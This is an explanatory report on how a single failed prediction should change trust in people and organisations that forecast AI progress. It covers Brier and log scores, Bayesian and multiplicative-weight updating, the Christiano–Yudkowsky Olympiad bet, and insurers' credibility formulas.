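# How much one resolved miss should change trust in an AI forecaster

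## What counts as a miss and how forecasts are scored

People and organisations that make forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict such things as test scores, company revenues and the year in which machines will match human workers. Most of them have only a few predictions old enough to check, so one wrong prediction can dominate a reputation. Suppose a forecaster's first four checkable predictions came true and the fifth, which everybody noticed, did not. How much trust an observer should withdraw after the fifth depends on how sure the forecaster claimed to be and on how much of any short record is luck.

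In this report, "AI forecaster" means a person or organisation that publishes predictions about AI. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase differently, for AI systems that forecast events of all kinds. Here, an AI system that makes forecasts is called a "forecasting system". The report is mainly about people and organisations, but it also discusses forecasting systems where the same question arises about them.

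### Resolved predictions and misses

A prediction is resolved once the outcome is known and someone has judged it against the prediction's stated terms. Many predictions are never resolved. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a number of old forecasts. Anyone with the measurements can judge a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast said that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, which can't be determined from the forecast's wording.

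A miss is a resolved forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability below 50% or stated a range that did not contain it. For example, a forecaster misses by giving 90% to an event that doesn't happen or 30% to one that does. The label is crude because forecasts of 51% and 99% each count as one miss if the event doesn't happen.

A forecast's deadline is part of its terms, so an event that happens late still counts as a miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report also grades predictions "partial" if they were right in direction but failed a specific condition. Its 69 graded predictions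 include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if they count as half a hit.

Judges also make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated system resolves questions correctly about 95% of the time. The errors hardly matter over a thousand questions, but in a record of five, one error could account for the only miss.

### Calibration and the two common scores

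A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the events it puts at 80% occur. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who updates them by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. A forecaster's own claim to be well calibrated is therefore weak evidence, and an observer has to look at results.

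Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated.

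A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event and it does not happen. The Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The forecaster gave a 10% chance to the event not happening, so the log score is −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30.

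| Probability given to the event | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Published scores are not always comparable because conventions vary. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. Some papers still do this, and on their scale the failed 90% forecast scores 1.62. For yes-or-no questions, halving the score converts it to the 0 to 1 scale. The forecasting website Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score so that higher is better, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

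Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. The Brier score has this property, and a little algebra shows why. If the event really has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score over many such cases is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who believes *q* does best by forecasting *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and the log score is strictly proper too.

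Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The rankings differ most over confident misses. Suppose two forecasters predict the same five events, four of which happen. One says 99% every time and the other says 60%. Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score used here. The bolder forecaster has a slightly better average Brier score, 0.196 against 0.200, but a much worse average log score, 0.93 against 0.59. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, so the same miss could lower a forecaster's standing much more on one site than on the other.

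### Skill, luck and the observer's opinion

The two terms in the formula above also separate the error a forecaster could have avoided from the error nobody could. Someone who correctly gives an event a 90% chance has a first term of zero but still has an expected Brier score of 0.09. The forecast will score 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and the difference is luck. Skill is the part of a forecaster's accuracy that persists from one set of forecasts to the next. Luck averages out much more over a hundred forecasts than over five. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of five unrelated events has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them fail to happen.

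Even a record of 30 questions contains a lot of luck. *Brier Score*, a post on the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts, roughly estimates that someone with a long-run average Brier score of 0.21 can score 0.16 in a 30-question competition by luck alone, an apparent improvement of about a quarter.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an opinion of a forecaster after a new result. The prior is the observer's opinion before the result. The likelihood is how probable the result would be if a particular view of the forecaster were true. Weighting the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the observer's opinion after the result.

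Suppose for simplicity that every forecaster is either sound or overconfident. Events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time if the forecaster is sound and 70% of the time if the forecaster is overconfident. An observer starts with a prior of 50% that a forecaster is sound, then sees four events happen that the forecaster had put at 90%. The likelihood of four successes is 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for a sound forecaster and 0.7⁴ = 0.24 for an overconfident one, so the posterior that this forecaster is sound is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.24), or 73%. This becomes the prior for a fifth forecast at 90%. A miss on that forecast has a likelihood of 10% if the forecaster is sound and 30% if not, so it lowers the posterior to 48%.

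In this toy case, one miss cancels four successes and leaves the observer roughly where they started. It doesn't come close to proving the forecaster bad. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which was made up. An observer who began at 90% would end at 89%. A better starting figure has to come from other forecasters' records. The weight then given to an individual's own record, relative to the group average, is called the credibility factor.

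### Why AI forecasters have short records

Longer records would settle the matter, but AI forecasters rarely have them, partly because the predictions people care about most concern the distant future. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. In the 2023 expert survey they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

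Short-term questions resolve sooner, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that the results reveal much about accuracy on long-term ones. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given test score next year and badly calibrated on when machines will reach general intelligence. For the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a panel rated open questions by importance and feasibility. Seven of nine forecasters gave a 4 or higher for importance to the question of how effective long-term AI forecasting can be, but the panel ranked it last for feasibility.

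Vague wording removes more predictions from the record. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that Andrew Mauboussin and Michael J. Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what probability they attached to common phrases. Most placed "a real possibility" between about 20% and 80%. If an event described that way does not happen, a reader who took the phrase to mean 80% will count a miss, but one who took it to mean 20% will not. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often gave no degree of confidence at all. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a fine result if the forecaster gave each of them 50% and a poor one if the forecaster gave each 90%. An observer cannot tell these cases apart without the numbers.

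Then there is the small number of questions that anyone asks in a comparable form. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise the difference may lie in the questions. Muehlhauser makes the same point with sport and weather, where plentiful data make good scores easier to get than they are for rare disasters. AI forecasters mostly choose their own questions, and not many of them:

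- The State of AI Report, with one of the longer public records, has averaged fewer than nine graded predictions a year since 2018.
- *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, yielded 15 individual numerical predictions to check for its first year, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Several tests that the group now thinks important did not exist when it wrote the scenario.
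- The researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, which *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores: five tasks at about 80% and five harder ones at about 20%. Perfect calibration on such a set would still produce two misses on average.

Surveys that put the same questions to many people make forecasters easier to compare. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers one with 421 participants. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced its successor, which lets people choose which questions to answer, so two participants may be scored on different sets. Forecasting systems can be scored on many more questions. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions automatically and resolved them within months, far more than any of these human forecasters has faced.

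### What a miss can change

When a forecast fails, an observer can revise their view of the world, of the forecaster's skill, or of the forecaster's confidence. People often confuse these revisions, and the first year of *AI 2027* shows why it helps to distinguish them.

The scenario predicted that AI systems would reach 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, treated such shortfalls as evidence about the world, and a reader could accept its revised timeline without thinking less of the forecasters. It estimated that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power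 and staff moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Whether to think less of the AI Futures Project's skill depends partly on how other forecasters did. Participants in the 2025 survey expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Progress on this test surprised forecasters generally, so the miss is little reason to rank the project below its peers.

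A forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still give them the wrong probabilities. Brier published a check of 85 rain forecasts that shows this pattern. It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher probability, but when they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Someone who knew this could still use the forecasts by reading "80% or more" as "about even". A single miss at 90% could come from this kind of overconfidence or from bad luck, and telling the two apart takes a larger set of forecasts, such as Brier's 85.

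## What one miss says, given the probability stated

The more confident a failed forecast was, the more it counts against the forecaster. Suppose again that every forecaster is either calibrated or overconfident. This time, an overconfident forecaster's claims come true 70% of the time, whatever probability it states between 80% and 99%. An observer starts out 80% sure that a given forecaster is calibrated.

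Bayes' rule is quickest to use with odds. An 80% belief that the forecaster is calibrated is odds of 4 to 1. The observer updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. A miss at 90% has a probability of 30% if the forecaster is overconfident and 10% if it is calibrated, so it favours overconfidence by 3 to 1. The odds of calibration fall to 4 to 3, which is a belief of 57%. At 99%, a calibrated forecaster misses 1% of the time. If an overconfident one still misses 30% of the time, a miss favours overconfidence by 30 to 1, and the 80% belief in calibration falls to 12%.

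| Probability stated | Chance of a miss if calibrated | Chance of a miss if overconfident | Ratio for overconfidence after a miss | Belief in calibration after a miss | Belief in calibration after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 73% | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 3 | 57% | 84% |
| 95% | 5% | 30% | 6 | 40% | 84% |
| 99% | 1% | 30% | 30 | 12% | 85% |

A hit moves the belief much less than a miss does, but hits are more likely, so the expected change is zero. Before a 90% forecast resolves, this observer thinks there is a 14% chance of a miss, which would lower the belief by 23 percentage points, and an 86% chance of a hit, which would raise it by about 4.

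These ratios depend on how overconfident the alternative forecaster is assumed to be. If that forecaster's 90% claims came true 85% of the time, a miss would favour overconfidence by only 1.5 to 1. A miss at 90% can never count against calibration by more than 10 to 1, because a calibrated forecaster misses 10% of such claims and no forecaster can miss more than 100%. An observer who starts out 80% confident that the forecaster is calibrated should therefore never end below about 29% after one such miss. For a miss at 99%, the limit is 100 to 1.

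A failed forecast at 50% gives no information about calibration. Overconfident forecasters push their probabilities too far from 50%, for example by saying 90% when the real chance is 70%, or 60% when it is 55%. A miss at 60% is therefore only slightly more likely for the overconfident forecaster (45%) than for a calibrated one (40%). At 50%, both see the event fail half the time. (A 50% forecast can't be a miss under the definition used here, though readers may remember it as one.) The forecaster may still know less than a rival who gave the actual outcome 80%, but that is a difference in skill rather than calibration.

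Very large ratios need a check on the judging, and rereading the terms of a failed 99% forecast can help more than any further arithmetic. Suppose judges wrongly resolve 5% of questions, the rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automated system. Judges would then record misses on 5.9% of a calibrated forecaster's 99% claims, mostly by mistake, and on 32% of an overconfident forecaster's. The ratio drops from 30 to about 5.4, and the observer's probability that the forecaster is calibrated ends at 42% instead of 12%.

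### How many misses to expect

A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events should expect one of them not to happen. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one miss is 65%. For an overconfident forecaster of the kind above, it is 97%. Someone who hears only that a forecaster missed at least once in ten tries therefore learns very little. A miss is only about 1.5 times as likely (97 to 65) if the forecaster is overconfident, so an 80% belief that the forecaster is calibrated should fall to 73%.

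Counting the hits as well can reverse the verdict.

| Misses in ten forecasts at 90% | Chance if calibrated | Chance if overconfident | Belief in calibration, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 3% | 98% |
| 1 | 39% | 12% | 93% |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 77% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 46% |

One miss in ten predictions should raise the observer's belief that the forecaster is well calibrated from 80% to 93%, because an overconfident forecaster would usually have missed more often. A second miss would bring that belief below 80%. These figures depend on the ten events being independent, but predictions about AI often fail together when one surprise upsets several of them.

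### Dividing trust among several forecasters

An observer who follows several forecasters can compare them with each other instead of with an imagined overconfident forecaster. The standard method gives each forecaster a weight. When a question resolves, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, one gives an event a 90% probability, the other gives it 60%, and it does not happen. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which rescale to 20% and 80%. If the event had happened, the weights would have been 60% and 40%. The observer's own forecast is the weighted average of the two forecasts, which was 75% before this question resolved.

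Statisticians call this a Bayesian mixture, and computer scientists class it as a "multiplicative weights" method. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that a betting market can do the same thing with money. Their traders follow the Kelly rule, which means each stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run if their own probabilities are right. The market price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. After the outcome, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave that outcome divided by the probability the market gave it, exactly as Bayes' rule would update the weights.

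The method comes with a guarantee. Add up log scores over any number of questions, with *L* for the observer's total and *Lᵢ* for the total of a forecaster whose starting weight was *wᵢ*. Then

*L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + ln(1/*wᵢ*).

The proof tracks one forecaster's weight. On each question, that weight is multiplied by the forecaster's probability for the outcome divided by the observer's. Over all the questions, these factors multiply to *e* raised to the power *L* − *Lᵢ*, so the final weight is *wᵢ* times that. No weight can exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives *L* − *Lᵢ* ≤ ln(1/*wᵢ*). If an observer starts with ten equally weighted forecasters, then however many questions there are, the observer's total log score can be worse than any one forecaster's by at most ln 10, or 2.30, which is the log score of one failed forecast at 90%.

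This holds even if no forecaster in the group is right. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes the method as nearly identical to Bayesian learning, except that the forecasters need not follow any strategy. But the guarantee covers only the observer's accuracy relative to the best forecaster in the group. If all the forecasters are poor, the observer will be poor too, and the forecaster with the most weight will only be the least inaccurate of a poor group.

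Under this rule, if a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the observer multiplies that forecaster's weight by zero, and no later success can restore it. In the market version, the trader bets everything against the event and goes bankrupt. A forecaster who said 1% keeps a hundredth of the old weight before rescaling and can recover.

Permanent exclusion makes sense if the forecaster meant 0% literally, but people often write 0% when they mean "very unlikely". One fix is "fixed share", which Herbster and Warmuth devised for cases where the best forecaster changes over time. After each update, the observer takes a small fraction of the total weight and splits it equally among the forecasters. If that fraction is 5% and there are two forecasters, the one who wrongly said 0% restarts at 2.5%. A fraction of zero gives the plain Bayesian mixture, and a fraction of 100% keeps the weights fixed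 (*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, 2008).

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares these rules on statistical models that forecast hard-drive failures. In the quarterly test, the plain mixture finished about 3 log units behind the best single model, roughly what the guarantee allows. The best fixed-share setting finished 420 units ahead of that model. However, weights that stayed equal throughout gained 402 of those 420 units, so almost all the benefit came from averaging the models rather than from changing trust in them. Forecasting hard-drive failures is very different from forecasting AI policy or AI capabilities, but the result is a reason not to assume that faster reweighting will necessarily help.

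### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have applied the weighting rule to their own forecasts. They had long disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer-term question on which their views implied different probabilities. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems and about 8% win gold.

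Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set the terms of their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave a chance of under 8%, and Yudkowsky over 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. Bronze or silver would not count, because Christiano thought those much likelier, at perhaps 20%.

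The post also stated the stakes: "If Eliezer wins, he gets 1 bit of epistemic credit." A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, so under the weighting rule a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. If the two started with equal weights, Yudkowsky would end with 67% and Christiano with 33%. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, about 1.1, which Christiano called an eighth of a bit. Equal starting weights would then become 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky.

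If the two men make the same bet with points and start with 1,000 each, the market price is 12%, halfway between their forecasts. By the Kelly rule, Christiano stakes 333 points against an AI winning gold, and Yudkowsky stakes 45 on it. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667.

Christiano originally presented the doubled weight in the main text as the natural consequence of losing. A commenter objected that the doubling did not follow from the bit of credit and was far too strong, particularly since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would multiply Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by about 1.005 without one. If the two start with equal trust, a factor of 1.05 changes the split to about 51 to 49.

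Christiano replied that the doubling was correct if each man were an entry in a mixture, or were betting credit by the Kelly rule, but he gave reasons to update less. Observers had other evidence about both men, and it was not independent of this result. The bet also compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, but people wanted to know whose underlying view of AI was right. Neither man had worked out a careful opinion, so it would be reasonable to update very little. Christiano agreed that the doubled weight was unreasonable as a prescription and moved it to a footnote, but left the bit of credit in the main text.

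Google DeepMind's AI systems came close to gold in 2024, reaching the silver standard with 28 points out of 42, but they needed two to three days of computing. On the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the probability of a gold medal by the end of 2025 was about 85% early that year and later fell to 45%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems within the time limits, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the contest's coordinators had graded Google DeepMind's answers. Christiano confirmed that the bet had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

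*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the result less than clear-cut, because the one unsolved problem was the hardest, which Christiano had singled out as the least likely to be solved. That is a fair point about Christiano's view of AI, but it earns little credit under the rule. Even if Yudkowsky had given the hardest problem an 8% chance of being solved, twice Christiano's 4%, the failure to solve it would have favoured Christiano by only 96 to 92. The wording of the gold question mattered more. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano later said he would have given 10% on a version allowing attempts until then, which would have reduced the ratio from 2 to 1.6.

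Yudkowsky won the bet, but both men missed, since both gave the actual outcome far less than a 50% chance. A reader's comment on the essay *Update more slowly!* warns that when every hypothesis under consideration gave the result a low probability, the right one may not be on the list. Others had given higher numbers, including a commenter on Christiano's post who said 30%. If the observer had begun with equal trust in all three, the weights after the medal would have been about 15% for Christiano, 30% for Yudkowsky and 56% for the commenter. Yudkowsky's share would have fallen from a third, even though it was still twice Christiano's.

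### What the medal was supposed to change

According to Christiano's post, written before the result, a gold medal would also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and the probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman AI, from 30% to about 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. So Christiano proposed to treat the medal as about equally strong evidence about the future of AI and about Yudkowsky's credibility. The commenter objected only to the update about Yudkowsky's credibility.

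A person can accept the first kind of update without accepting the second. A forecaster who gave gold an 8% chance for good reasons has still learned that AI is better at mathematics than expected. Other people's trust in that forecaster depends on whether someone else predicted the result and would do so again.

Anyone who makes both updates has to avoid counting the medal twice. Suppose an observer raises the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% and gives Yudkowsky more weight, both because of the medal. If the observer then raises the probability again because Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff, that counts the medal a second time, unless the observer worked out the first update without reference to either man's views.

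Christiano also expected that losing would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and a sign that Christiano's own ranges were too narrow. Christiano gave 92% to no gold medal, so by the comparison at the start of this section, the miss favours overconfidence by 30 to 8, or 3.75 to 1. That lowers an 80% belief in Christiano's calibration to 52%. Yudkowsky gave 84% to no gold medal, and the same test lowers an 80% belief in Yudkowsky's calibration to 68%. This result is stronger evidence about whether Christiano was overconfident than about which of the two to follow.

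### Reasons to count the medal for less

A miss should count for less if the forecast was made in haste. Christiano first called an Olympiad win "significantly more than 5 years away", then revised that sharply within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. There had been no news about AI in between. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano blamed the miss on a habit of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field and a desire to stay consistent with the earlier, lower numbers. Yudkowsky had also picked the claim on which the two differed most. A rival who can choose the question will tend to find a forecaster's worst number, which is a poor sample of the rest.

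An observer can allow for this by pulling both forecasts towards their midpoint of 12%. If only half the gap between them reflects a real difference in outlook, the forecasts become 10% and 14%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, and trust that started equal becomes 58 to 42. If only a quarter of the gap is real, the ratio is 1.18 and the split is 54 to 46. Reducing the ratio to 1.05 requires treating about 93% of the gap as noise. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that betting cautiously has the same effect, because a trader who stakes only a fraction of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies part of the way towards the market price. They justify the fraction by how much evidence the trader has compared with the market. The adjustment also protects a trader who says 0%, because it raises their effective forecast above zero.

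Someone deciding which man's considered theory of AI to believe is right to give a miss less weight if the guess was hasty. Haste matters less to someone who mainly reads these forecasters' quick public guesses, because a quick guess that went wrong is a fair sample of what comes next.

Christiano's other main reason was that the question was not closely related to the real dispute. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes the bet as a weak test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. That was a sound argument in 2022, before anyone knew the outcome. But it is hard to reconcile with Christiano's plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because such a loosely related result should not have changed his view on the central question that much.

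Luck in the choice of problems also weakened the test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the hardest problems at about 50. All five problems the AI systems solved were rated 25 or lower. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated that low. Christiano had estimated in advance that an AI able to handle only the more mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. With an ordinary set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won.

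Epoch AI also argued that earlier models had shown nearly this level of ability by the spring of 2025. That makes the medal weak evidence of progress in the months before the contest, but the bet covered the years from 2022. Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over that longer period had been near the 90th percentile of expectations, and that this mattered more than any bias in the original estimate. Christiano's underlying view was therefore partly wrong, and haste and an easy set of problems don't fully explain the miss.

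Evidence already counted reduces the effect of a new result only where the two overlap. An observer who has read both men for 15 years and come out evenly divided should still move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, however much evidence went into the even split. The prediction market gives an idea of the overlap. Suppose an observer used the market's price only to judge whether an AI would win gold. With gold at 45%, the observer should already have put 56% of the weight on Yudkowsky, which is the average of 67% (if an AI wins gold) and 48% (if none does), weighted by the chance of each outcome. The July announcement would then move the figure from 56% to 67%. For someone who had already adjusted, it would be a mistake to start again from 50% or to double the odds from 56%.

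All these discounts fit one formula. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) gives the general form of the weighting rule, in which the observer multiplies each forecaster's weight by *e* to the power −*η* times that forecaster's loss, where *η* is the learning rate. With log scores, this means raising each likelihood ratio to the power *η*. At *η* = 1 the observer follows Bayes' rule exactly. A ratio of 2 becomes 1.41 at *η* = 0.5 and 1.05 at *η* = 0.07. At 0.07, it would take about 14 such results, all in Yudkowsky's favour, to produce the doubling that Bayes' rule gives after one.

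Learning that slowly loosens the limit on the observer's losses. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that, at learning rate *η*, the observer's total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most (ln *N*)/*η*, where *N* is the number of forecasters. With two forecasters, the limit is 0.69 under full updating (*η* = 1) and 9.8 at a rate of 0.07, which is more than the combined log score of four failed forecasts at 90%. An observer who updates by a factor of 1.05 each time could keep trusting the worse forecaster for years.

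The three reasons together bring the ratio down to 1.05 only if each cuts the evidence to about two-fifths of its strength. Those cuts are too large for someone who only wants to know whose guesses about AI and mathematics to follow, because neither haste nor remoteness matters much for that purpose. For the wider dispute about how AI will develop, it is reasonable to halve the strength of the evidence because of haste and halve it again because of remoteness. The ratio is then about 1.2, which shifts trust from 50–50 to 54–46.

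## Weighing a short record against a group average

To apply Bayes' rule to a single miss, an observer has to say in advance how an overconfident forecaster would behave, and often nobody knows. It is easier to estimate a forecaster's future average score from its few results so far and the average score of similar forecasters. Insurers have worked on the same kind of problem for more than a century, and they have a short formula for how far one new result should move the estimate.

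### The insurance problem

Workmen's compensation insurance pays employees for injuries at work. An insurer that knows only that a new customer is a machine shop should charge the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident record, which may be the better guide if the shop is large. Whitney used this example in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) to ask how to balance the two when they disagree. Insurers call adjusting a customer's rate for its own record "experience rating".

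Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, gives the Swiss car tariff of 1963 as an example. A new owner started at grade 9 of 22 and moved up three grades for each accident and down one for each year without an accident, so one accident cancelled three clean years.

Whitney noted that the problem does not arise in life insurance, because a person dies only once and so has no individual record to weigh against the group average. Someone whose only prediction is the year AGI will arrive likewise has no track record, so an observer can rely only on the group average.

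### The full-credibility rule

The earliest approach was to ask how long a record must be before the insurer can rely on it alone. Mowbray, in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), called a rate dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen distance of the true rate. Mowbray's examples use a 90% probability and a 10% margin. If 5.5% of workers suffer a temporary disability each year, the insurer needs to observe 4,605 workers. If 6 in 10,000 die in accidents, it needs 448,264 workers to estimate the death rate equally well.

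Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance rates, later stated the standard as a number of claims. Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962) gives 1,082 as a common choice. This is the expected number of claims needed for a 90% chance that the actual number will be within 5% of it. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate and *N* is the expected number, the actual number has a standard deviation of √*N* and falls within 1.645 standard deviations of *N* about 90% of the time. The 5% limit therefore requires 1.645√*N* to be no more than 0.05*N*, so *N* must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

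A record that long had "full credibility", and the insurer could set the rate from it without looking at the group. Longley-Cook calls the two percentages arbitrary. A 99% chance of being within 2.5% would require 10,623 claims, and a 90% chance of being within 10% would require only 271.

For shorter records, insurers mixed the customer's own average with the group rate. They gave the customer's average a weight of *Z* = √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims, and gave the group rate the rest. Five claims would get a weight of 7%, and 271 claims a weight of 50%. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains the square root. The variance of an average (its mean squared distance from its expected value) is proportional to 1/*n*. Multiplying the average by *Z* multiplies its variance by *Z*², or *n*/1,082, so the *n* cancels. Chance then moves the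 premium no more for a small customer than for one with the 1,082 claims needed for full credibility.

The square-root rule keeps premiums steady but ignores how much customers really differ. If all forecasters were equally skilled, every difference between their records would be luck, and the right weight for an individual record would be zero. The rule would still give it 100% after 1,082 forecasts. Whitney had already seen that the weight must depend on how widely the true hazards vary within a class. Whitney's 1918 formula calculates the weight by dividing the customer's expected number of accidents by that number plus a constant, which insurers were to set by judgement. But the square-root rule was still the usual one when Longley-Cook wrote.

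### Deriving the weight

Bühlmann (1965, published 1967) proved a formula of Whitney's type without assuming any particular distribution of claims or of customers. The argument also applies to forecasters.

Let *μ* be a forecaster's long-run average Brier score, which the observer wants to know, and let *m* be the group's average. Forecasters' long-run averages vary around *m* with variance *τ*², which is the variation in skill. A forecaster's single results vary around that forecaster's own *μ* with variance *σ*², which is luck, so the average *x̄* of the *n* results so far varies around *μ* with variance *σ*²/*n*.

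The observer estimates *μ* by *Zx̄* + (1 − *Z*)*m*. The error in this estimate is

*Z*(*x̄* − *μ*) + (1 − *Z*)(*m* − *μ*).

Squaring the error and averaging over all forecasters and all possible results gives

expected squared error = *Z*²*σ*²/*n* + (1 − *Z*)²*τ*².

The product of the two parts drops out because luck averages zero at every level of skill. The term containing *σ*² is the harm from believing a lucky or unlucky record, and it grows as *Z* rises. The term containing *τ*² is the harm from treating an unusual forecaster as an average one, and it shrinks as *Z* rises. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

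2*Zσ*²/*n* = 2(1 − *Z*)*τ*².

Solving for *Z* gives

*Z* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = *σ*²/*τ*².

*k* is the variance due to luck in a single result divided by the variance in skill between forecasters. It is also the number of results at which a forecaster's own record and the group average get equal weight. *Z* approaches 100% as the record grows but never reaches it.

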